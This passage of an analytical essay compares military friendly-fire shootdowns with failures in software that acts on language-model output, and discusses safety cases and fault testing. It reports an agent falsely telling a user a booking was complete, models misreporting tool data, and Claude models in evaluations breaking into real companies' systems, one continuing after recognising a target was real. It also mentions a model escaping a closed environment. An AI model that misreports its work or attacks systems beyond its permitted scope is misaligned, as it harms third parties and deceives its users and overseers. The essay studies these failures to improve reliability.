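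Public figures also cannot show whether friendly fire has become more or less common. That would require knowing how often friendly aircraft came within range of units that could have fired on them, and how often those units identified them correctly. Neither the Army nor the Navy has published such counts for these operations. Sortie counts are a poor substitute because one flight may pass ten batteries and another none.

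A long period without a shootdown would be weaker evidence that the repairs had worked than it might seem. In the first month of the 2003 war, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,500. If that rate had not changed, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no shootdowns in the next 61,500 sorties. Being reasonably sure that the repairs had lowered the rate would therefore require at least that many sorties without a shootdown, in a war where aircraft flew near Patriot batteries about as often. The 2003 rate is itself uncertain because it is based on only two losses.

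Close calls would be a more useful measure because there should be many more of them. A military could count how often its systems label a friendly aircraft as a threat and a crew then corrects the mistake before firing. But close calls usually become public only when something worse happens nearby. The near miss on the second F/A-18 in the Red Sea became known through an investigation into the shootdown of the jet ahead of it.

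## How language model output misleads the systems that use it

The missile crews in these cases acted on symbols that other equipment had produced. Computer programs now similarly act on text from language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. These programs check a model's answer only for the problems their developers anticipated, so they can act on nonsense that a person might notice.

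### From text to action

Suppose a shop uses a model to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. A refund takes three steps:

1. The model writes its decision in a fixed format. This may be a label ("refund"), a structured record with named fields (action: refund; amount: 40), or a tool call, which is a request for another program to run with stated inputs.
2. A parser, which is a small conventional program, checks the form. It confirms that the action is on the list of permitted actions and that the amount is a number.
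3. The payment program acts on the record. It is the consuming system, meaning an automated system that takes a model's output as input and acts on it.

If the model writes 400 instead of 40, the parser accepts the record, because 400 is also a number. The developers could cap refunds at $100, but the parser would still accept a $40 refund for a kettle that arrived undamaged, because it checks only the record's format and cannot check the kettle's condition.

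Checking the format of a model's output is still worthwhile, because a parser can catch format errors. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a common codebase for systems in which several models work together, analyzes why one such system failed when it ran on a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Format errors made up 53 and 57 percent of the failures on two sets of questions, and about a fifth on another. The other failures were wrong answers, which a parser passes if they are in the right format.

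A tool's result usually goes back to the model as text, and the model then chooses the next step. A model working in this loop is called an agent, and it both sends and receives at the interface. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was supposed to book flights. The agent clicked through the pages without taking the snapshots that would have shown whether the booking had gone through. It then wrote that it could see the reservation details, created two real, correctly formatted calendar events marked "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

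### Five failures and the evidence for them

Cemri, Pan and colleagues made the best-known attempt to classify such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected 1,642 traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Human experts had first read 150 traces closely to build the classification, which has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Flaws in system design accounted for 44.2 percent of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3 percent, and poor checking of the result for 23.5 percent.

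The middle group is closest to an interface failure, so on this evidence roughly a third of the failures arose between agents. The figure is approximate because the causes often interact, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later classification, allows several labels for one failure for that reason. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that a developer cannot tell from a system's design which of the 14 kinds of failure it is most likely to show. Cemri and colleagues also argue that better models alone will not be enough, since capable people can fail too in a badly structured organization. The Black Hawk case is a fair example of such a failure.

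The table lists five failures that resemble those in the shootdowns.

| Failure | Military counterpart | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Text whose source the model cannot verify | An enemy can copy an unencrypted Mode 1 code | Experiments with faulty tools; real incidents in 2026 |
| An empty, cut-off or refused answer read as a finding | Patriot counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile | Experiments, some on live commercial services |
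| A well-formed label with two meanings | The Black Hawks' code was valid in Turkey but wrong in the zone | Experiments on live commercial services |
| Models that agree because they share errors | Patriot batteries agreed on a missile that was not there | Experiments |
| An action that is harmless in a test but real in live use | The same order prepared launchers in one mode and fired them in another | Real incidents in 2026 |

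All five have some support besides the analogy with the shootdowns, but the idea that a chain of automated systems could turn an error in a model's output into a serious accident comes mainly from that analogy. Most of the experiments measured what a model wrote, or how often a group of models was wrong, and not the damage done by a program that acted on the output.

### Text from a source the model cannot check

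A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question, and any web pages or tool results as one long text. Markers separate the parts, and developers can train models to give tool results less authority than the operator's instructions. But the model usually cannot check who wrote a web page or whether a database record is true. It has no equivalent of the encrypted exchange in Mode 4, so anyone who can change the text it reads can supply false information, or instructions that the model may follow.

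In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of the problem, in which the tool was faulty but nobody was trying to deceive the model. They asked the model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance or a patient's latest blood result, and the tool returned unusable data. They ran the main test on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 688 questions, and a larger model from the same family sorted the answers.

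When the tool reported an error, the model never misreported the result. When the tool reported success but returned a garbled value, the model gave a misleading answer 23.3 percent of the time. The rate was 18.6 percent when the value was out of date or unavailable. A misleading answer either stated a value the data did not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. Sethi and colleagues call this "dishonest", which suggests more about the model's motives than the experiment can show.

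The tool's report that it had worked was therefore decisive, although the model had no independent reason to accept it. The test did not measure how often a deliberate deception would succeed. The rate could well be higher, because many of the garbled values in the test were obvious nonsense, whereas an attacker would choose plausible text. But Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may make this mistake less often. Three other models showed the same pattern, but none of them was a leading model of 2026.

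### An empty answer read as a finding

In the same experiment, the tools sometimes reported success but returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash misreported 8.1 percent of these empty results and 3.5 percent of results that broke off before the value. Replacing a missing value with text seems to be riskier than leaving it out, since the model misreported 45.3 percent of results in which the word "redacted" appeared in place of the value.

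An empty search result is harder to interpret, because it may be correct. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial online services that agents can query, such as directories of people and companies. Many of these services return the same success code and zero results whether no records matched or the service did not recognize a search term. In runs where an unrecognized term caused the empty result, the models noticed a problem 12 percent of the time and never fixed it. In 41 percent of these runs they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12 percent they made up a figure.

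How strongly a search result of zero suggests that no records exist depends on how often searches fail, just as the significance of a missing IFF reply depends on how often IFF fails. Suppose that of 100 searches, 10 return zero because there are no matching records, and another 10 return zero because the service does not recognize the search term, even though matching records exist. An agent that reads every zero as "none exist" will be wrong about half of them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool, unlike many other tools, cannot return an error when it misses something, because it cannot detect the miss.

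A partial answer can mislead in the same way. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools for biology, gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records to an agent, which then reports on "the records". The report is misleading because the agent left out the limit of 1,000.

Developers often use one model as a judge to grade another's output, and sometimes the judge itself declines to answer. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another declined none. A grading program designed to read a score may record a refusal as a formatting error. The missing grades are also unlikely to be a random sample, since a judge may decline mostly medical or other sensitive items.

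Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 answers, fails 15 and declines to score 25. A program that drops the refusals reports a pass rate of 80 percent, and one that counts them as failures reports 60 percent. The true rate would be 85 percent if every declined answer was good. How a program treats refusals hardly matters when they are rare. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) excluded unreadable scores from its comparisons, but these made up less than 3 percent of the scores from each of its seven judges.

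### A valid label with two meanings

Most of the zeros that Li and colleagues studied came from ordinary words. They sent four searches to one people-search service, each for senior managers at companies of a certain size, and all four returned a success code.

| Seniority | Number of employees | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
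| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

The service used a comma in the range "51 to 200 employees" and "vp" for vice presidents. A search with the full title returned no one. A search with a hyphen in the range returned 160,884 records, the same number as a search with no size limit, because the service dropped the limit without a warning. Li and colleagues consider the hyphen error more dangerous because an empty result might make someone suspicious, while a long list of records looks like a success.

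They used the same comparison to test services automatically. For each search term, they sent one query without the term, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value that a model might write. If the altered query gave the same result as the valid one, the service had interpreted the altered value correctly. If it gave the same result as the query without the term, the service had ignored the term. They tried 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors. Where the service's published description listed its limits in a form software could check, all 111 bad values produced an error message. Where only a sentence for human readers explained the limits, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently.

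Twelve models then had to use such services for tasks in everyday English. They chose a wrong word in all 88 attempts when the description gave only examples of the permitted words, but made no such mistake in 89 attempts when it also included the full list in machine-readable form. The models were the same in both conditions, so the fault lay in the description. The researchers had picked terms whose permitted values the vendors had not fully published, so 88 out of 88 isn't a general failure rate. Several of the researchers also work for Monid, whose service carried the queries.

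Missing input limits may be common. In 2,501 public descriptions of online services, Li and colleagues found that only 15.2 percent of the 721,320 inputs had any limit that software could check. Similar confusion occurs between agents. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, a login failed because the field called "username" required a phone number.

All of this concerns words that a model sends to a search service or a login page. The mechanism would be the same if a model labeled a message "urgent" because the customer was angry, and a program that dispatches repair crews treated the label as a report of a gas leak. But the argument for that case rests on analogy.

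### Models that agree because they make the same mistakes

A developer who distrusts one model may ask several and take the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, proposes making business systems reliable through redundancy and consensus between agents. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes, just as the value of agreement between the Patriot batteries depended on how independent they were.

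Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from picking wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

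Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by twenty firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen at random. Only agreement that comes from shared mistakes is a problem, and the difference between these figures doesn't isolate it. Firms with perfect judgment would all interview the same people and leave out 75 percent.

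Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that removes the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two independent models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree on 82 percent of them, because both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5, where zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

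Across 130 models, more capable models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. In a separate test, nine models judged 39 others and gave higher scores to those that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They caution that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes it.

Newer models have not escaped the pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers in cases where the correct choice was known. They summarized each panel by the number of independent judges whose votes would carry the same statistical weight. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, that number is

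*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The table gives their results on 400 pairs of answers. The study's open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much smaller than the others.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
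| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right rises from 92 percent to about 95 percent. If their errors were independent, it would rise to more than 99 percent.

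The last row of the table shows that greater independence does not always make a panel more accurate. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more varied, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong models alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language model judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if they had voted independently. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human readers about what a sentence implies, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

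Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best of them scored 90.5 percent. But both studies used an answer key to identify the best model, and a user would have to choose it without one. On Kohli's main set of questions, the panel scored 72.0 percent, about 4.5 points more than the average judge, so voting was still better on average than picking a judge at random.

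Studies differ on how strongly models' errors are correlated. At the high end, models that failed a question in the Colombian study chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models gave rough numerical estimates. Averaging the estimates left their shared error in place, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports the lowest figures, with pairs of models agreeing on wrong answers only 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. A common origin made no clear difference in that study, and Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. Buying models from several suppliers therefore looks like weak protection, even if the correlation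 depends on the task.

### A test that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. The main source is the company's own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In these tests, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information. This harms nobody inside a sealed test network. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

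Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither company knew about the connection. It does not say which company was supposed to block it, or what either had told the other. The models treated whatever they could reach as part of the exercise, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

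- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke into the company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognized in each run that the system was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's written reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
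- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

The year was in fact 2026. Like the F-15 pilot who attributed a friendly reply to faulty equipment, Mythos 5 explained the evidence away and kept the premise. The false premise came from the prompt, which the models had little means of checking at the start, so these incidents are also real examples of unverifiable text. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installed packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. If so, the scanner acted on a model's output because of its own assumption.

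Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people want. This convincingly explains how the incidents began, but it does not account for Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Recognizing a real company's system and continuing to attack it would be enough to fail an honest check. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short regardless of what the model believed about its surroundings. The company has an obvious interest in how people classify the incidents, and in July it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

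The tests also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public models, because the purpose was to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Leaving them out was reasonable only if the network had no connection to the internet, and nobody had checked every possible route before the tests began.

The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the intrusions only because it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a closed environment, whereas the Claude models had an open path.

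Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Like a count of sorties flown during a war, the total may include cases in which the failure could not have happened. Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a live connection, and a model in a sealed network could not have reached a real company whatever it did.

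## What a safety case should say about systems that use a model's output

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. When other software acts on a language model's output, that software is part of the setting.

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every system that uses the model's output, because customers build many of these systems after the model's release and rarely describe them to anyone. A deployer is a company that uses the model in its own product or operations. Its engineers know what their system does with an answer, but little about how the developer trained the model, how it fails for other customers, or how the next version will differ.

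*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this from the deployer's side. It describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write robot software. DeepMind had published a safety case in 2025 arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

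RobotCorp could use little of DeepMind's argument, which covered use inside Google and relied on supervision that customers do not receive with the model. The argument also addressed only severe harm, which outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. RobotCorp's limit was a loss of $10 million or a single death.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and filters. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They wanted the case to state what behavior would invalidate it, because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities it said the model lacked. DeepMind may have intended the case only as a research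 exercise, but a deployer would need answers to all these questions.

### Three ways to limit the claim

A developer could limit the safety case to named uses, such as summarizing documents for a person to read. Testers can then connect the model to the actual receiving system, so their evidence matches the claim. However, the case would not cover customers with any other use. A named use can also change without anyone noticing. If an office starts feeding its summaries to a program that settles insurance claims, the model is still "summarizing documents", but no person is reading the summaries any more.

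Barrett and colleagues prefer that developers publish the conditions that every system using a model's output must meet. Suppliers in other safety-critical industries already do this. Makers of electronic safety equipment provide a safety manual under IEC 61508, makers of car parts list their "assumptions of use" under ISO 26262, and railway suppliers state "safety application conditions" under EN 50129. In assume-guarantee terms, these conditions are the supplier's assumptions, written out for whoever has to satisfy them. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to describe known failure modes and tie test results to an identified version of the model. They found that developers of the most advanced models do not currently give customers safety cases of this kind.

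One set of conditions can serve thousands of customers, so this approach takes little work per customer. But the developer has to guess what will matter in systems it has never seen, and may write conditions so general that every deployer can claim to meet them. A condition such as "Ensure appropriate human oversight" would not have helped RobotCorp much. Somebody also has to check that deployers comply, and a company that sells access to a model has little incentive to turn customers away.

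Only a separate safety case for each deployment examines the actual combination of model and receiver, but this option takes by far the most work. In the RobotCorp trial, a team of four, with two people supporting them, worked for 12 weeks and still had not gathered the evidence for the new controls. They changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months. If 1,000 deployers each did that much work, the total would exceed 300 person-years, and much of that time would go to learning the same things about the same model.

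The RobotCorp case also shows how easily a thorough argument can leave out interface failures. The team set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the agent would cause unacceptable harm in three months. They allotted half of this to harm involving human malice, a quarter to scheming and a quarter to mistakes. They developed the scheming branch in detail and left mistakes, with an allowance of 1 in 40,000, to another case outside the project. That was reasonable in a trial about scheming, but a real deployer would also have to address mistakes, which would include a misread label or a reply that never arrives.

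The workable arrangement that takes the least work is probably for the developer to publish conditions and name the uses it rules out, and for each deployer to write a case about its own receiver. The length of that case should depend on what the receiver can do before a person looks. A program that drafts replies for an employee to send may need a one-page case, while one that moves money or controls machinery needs something closer to the RobotCorp case.

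### What an interface statement should contain

The developer's conditions and the deployer's case need a shared description of what passes between the two systems, which an interface statement can provide. The table gives invented entries for a model that screens incoming messages and a program that blocks them, alongside a shootdown in which the same kind of information was missing or wrong.

| Item | Entry for the message screener | Shootdown |
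|---|---|---|
| What each output means | "Malicious" means an attempt to steal a password or install software, not unwanted advertising | The Black Hawks' Mode 1 code was valid in Turkey but wrong in the no-fly zone |
| How long it stays valid | Ten minutes, because a page that the message links to can change | Leveson and colleagues report that the AWACS computer kept moving the Black Hawks' tracks at their last known speed after contact faded |
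| What silence means | No verdict within five seconds means "not screened" | Patriot counted the Tornado's missing reply as a sign of a missile |
| How uncertainty is passed on | Error rates, the traffic on which testers measured them, and any errors shared with other models | Agreement between Patriot batteries made a false missile track more convincing before the F/A-18 was lost |
| Which mode the receiver is in | The receiver reports whether it is logging, holding or blocking messages | In automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers led to the firing on the F/A-18 |
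| How the source is verified | A digital signature shows that the verdict came from the screening service | The battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes with which to check a reply |
| Who is told when the model changes | Named employees of the deployer, 30 days ahead, with a copy to test | Nobody told the F-15 pilots about the Black Hawks' exemption |

A safety case should have a separate entry for each reason the model's answer may be missing or incomplete. The model may refuse to judge a message, the connection may time out, or the answer may break off halfway. If all three reach the receiver as an empty field, its programmers cannot treat them differently, so the sender should give each its own code.

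A confidence score alone does not convey uncertainty properly either. Suppose half the messages in a test set are malicious, and 90 percent of the messages that score 0.9 are malicious. In live traffic with one malicious message in 10,000, a message with the same score has only about a 0.09 percent chance of being malicious. To calculate this, the deployer needs the error rates behind the score and a count of malicious messages in its own traffic.

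The deployer also has to tell whoever maintains the model whether the receiving system only logs the model's verdicts or uses them to block messages. Engineers who think the verdicts only go into a log may lower the threshold for flagging a message so that they catch more attacks. The extra false flags do little harm until the deployer switches from logging to blocking.

A signature proves where a verdict came from, but the verdict may still be wrong. The RobotCorp case sensibly counts the agent's comments, tests and descriptions of its own work as evidence only if an independent check confirms them.

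Changes are the hardest item to keep current, because both the developer and the deployer can make them. RobotCorp treats the model version, the software around it and its permissions as a single configuration. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the new configuration passes its tests. This rule would apply when a deployer gives an old model new permissions, a change that an announcement from the developer would not cover. GAO reported that the US military took hundreds of corrective actions after the 1994 shootdown, including adding Black Hawk flight times to the daily Air Tasking Order. This told pilots about upcoming Black Hawk flights but not about new exemptions from the rules.

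### What the EU AI Act requires

Barrett and colleagues' recommendations are not binding, but the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the information must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers must also keep it up to date, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the duty generally does not cover models released under free and open-source licenses.

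The Act also sets minimum contents, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*. They include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies, the date and method of release, how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, and the versions of related software.

The item on outside software comes closest to an interface statement. But a developer could satisfy its wording by explaining how programs connect to the model, without saying what a missing answer means or how long a label stays true. The broader duty to explain the model's limitations could cover both points if regulators read it that way, although developers may also protect trade secrets. An updated document is a weaker safeguard than a message to a named person, because the deployer has to notice the update. Developers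 also owe the duty to deployers, not the reverse, so it does not ensure that developers learn which mode a receiver is in.

### A model that blocks messages

Suppose the screening model handles 200,000 messages a day, of which 20 are malicious, and the receiver automatically blocks whatever the model flags. The model catches all 20 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 200. By the same reasoning as for the missile alarms, only 20 of the 220 blocks, or about 9 percent, are correct.

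The developer could truthfully report that the model passes 99.9 percent of harmless messages. Whether that is good enough depends on the deployer's traffic. About 91 percent of the same model's blocks would be right during an attack with 2,000 malicious messages a day, but every block would be wrong on a day with no malicious messages.

To reduce the false blocks, the deployer adds a second model and blocks a message only when both models flag it. Assume for now that the second model also catches all 20. If *s* is the share of the first model's false flags that the second repeats, the share of blocks that are right is

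20 / (20 + 200*s*).

| Share of false flags repeated | Harmless messages blocked per day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 99% |
| 1% | 2 | 91% |
| 10% | 20 | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 17% |
| 100% | 200 | 9% |

The top row applies if the second model also flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages and its errors are independent of the first model's. A repeat rate of 1 percent is ten times higher, but the result is still useful. At 50 percent, the deployer blocks five harmless messages for every malicious one, despite running two models.

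The deployer has to measure this share. RobotCorp planned to check the agent's code with several automated tools, but its team objected that the plan assumed the tools would make different mistakes. They proposed measuring whether the tools miss the same faults. The owner of a message screener can run a similar check in an afternoon by taking a day's false flags from the first model and counting how many the second repeats. A sample of 200 false flags is easily enough to distinguish a share of 1% from one of 50%.

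The second model can also miss real attacks. If it recognizes only 18 of the 20, two malicious messages get through every day, or about 730 a year. At this volume an employee might be a better second check, since reviewing 220 flagged messages at a minute each takes less than four hours. The employee should judge each message before reading the model's reasons. RobotCorp's plan similarly requires reviewers to examine a change before they see the agent's explanation of it.

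### Testing the joined systems

These calculations assume that both models answer on time and that the receiver interprets the answers correctly. To find out what happens otherwise, engineers can cause faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that they do this at chosen interfaces because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces a version of the method to Netflix, whose engineers deliberately broke parts of their running service to see whether the rest would keep working.

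The table gives four tests for the message screener.

| Test | What the engineers do | A safe response by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Drop replies | Disconnect the second model | Hold flagged messages and alert an employee |
| Delay replies | Deliver each verdict 15 minutes late | Discard the expired verdict and ask again |
| Swap modes | Switch the receiver from logging to blocking | Block nothing until an employee confirms the change |
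| Change a label's meaning | Make "malicious" include unwanted advertising | Reject verdicts that use an unfamiliar version of the labels |

The safe response to a missing reply depends on the receiver. Suppose the second model is down for an hour, during which the first flags about nine messages, on average eight harmless and one malicious. A receiver that treats a missing reply as disagreement lets the malicious message through, while one that treats it as agreement blocks the eight harmless ones. Holding all nine until the second model is back avoids both errors, as long as none of the harmless ones is urgent. The Patriot crew who saw the Tornado as an incoming missile could not wait as safely.

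A change in a label's meaning is the hardest of these faults to detect, because the receiver can reject an unfamiliar version only if the developer remembered to change the version number. As a backup, the deployer can send the model the same few hundred known messages every day and check whether its verdicts change, much as a ship's crew can test their IFF on known friends.

Researchers have already built tools for some of this work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that can delay a model's response or report that a tool is missing, and that marks the fault in the log so engineers can trace its effects. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists seven kinds of fault, including partial replies, outdated information and contradictory evidence. It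 tests plausible but wrong answers separately because they do not trigger ordinary error messages.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) specifies how to produce such an answer. The tool call succeeds, but the experimenters change a number by 20 to 60 percent, drop an item from a list or replace a field. Neither this study nor the list of seven includes a change in the receiver's mode, which was the decisive fault in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. Both also cover only faults that pass from a tool to an agent, whereas a blocking program must be tested with faults in the model's own output. *When Messages Go Wrong* mentions one tool, AgentChaos, that alters the model's replies.

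A system can also appear to pass a test because the fault never occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two of the four faults occurred only if the agent tried to use a particular tool, which happened in 71 and 74 percent of trials. The researchers excluded every trial without a fault, which left 1,694 of 1,920. If a fault occurs in 71 percent of trials and half the agents that encounter it fail, the failure rate is 50 percent. Counting the trials without a fault as passes would make it look like 36 percent.

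The pattern of faults also matters, because a receiver that handles a dead connection well may still fail when the connection comes and goes, as the IFF on the Gettysburg did. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tests agents with permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. The tests draw on incidents from 1,774 software projects that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The testing tool also marks each false reply as injected, which is sensible because tests can reach real systems.

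None of this replaces testing against an attacker, who looks for faults that random tests miss. Under RobotCorp's plan, people attack repeatedly, learning which attempts the controls rejected before they try again. Someone sending malicious messages could do the same by watching which ones get through.

### Where the comparison with the shootdowns breaks down

Software is much easier to test than an air defense system. Patriot's trainers could not reproduce the false missile tracks, but engineers can replay a recorded day of 200,000 messages through a copy of the joined systems with one fault introduced, then repeat the test with a different fault. If the receiver never acts unsafely during a replay, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 67,000 messages would lead to an unsafe action under that fault, provided that future traffic resembles that day's.

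A deployer can also undo many of a program's actions, for example by releasing a blocked message, but only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm over $460 million. They also cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. Both incidents happened without a language model, because faulty software had a trusted route to other systems and controls failed. A safety case should therefore state how long each action stays reversible and who would notice that it was wrong. Where possible, the receiver should hold a message instead of deleting it.

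In other respects, language models are harder to assure. Engineers can specify every valid IFF reply because its form is fixed, but they cannot do that for open-ended text. Restricting the model to three labels makes its output easy to check, but nobody can list every message that deserves each label. Engineers had programmed Patriot's criteria for recognizing missiles, so the British inquiry could identify the ones that were too broad and ask for tighter ones. A language model may have no comparable written rule for "malicious", and retraining it to correct one mistake may change its other answers.

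Models also change more often than military equipment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining, new data and access to more tools. Each change can make earlier test results obsolete. If a developer released a new version every month and RobotCorp needed two weeks to test it, the agent could only propose code almost half the time. RobotCorp could keep using an old version for as long as the developer offered it, but would miss any improvements in the new one. Military procedures can also change within days even when equipment does not, as happened with Patriot's launchers, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

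The shootdowns also involved forces whose commanders could order changes. The task force commander in 1994 could have told every pilot in the operation to use the same code. A model's developer has no such authority over the companies that use its output. It can write conditions into a contract, but it can cut off customers who break them only if it finds out about the violations.
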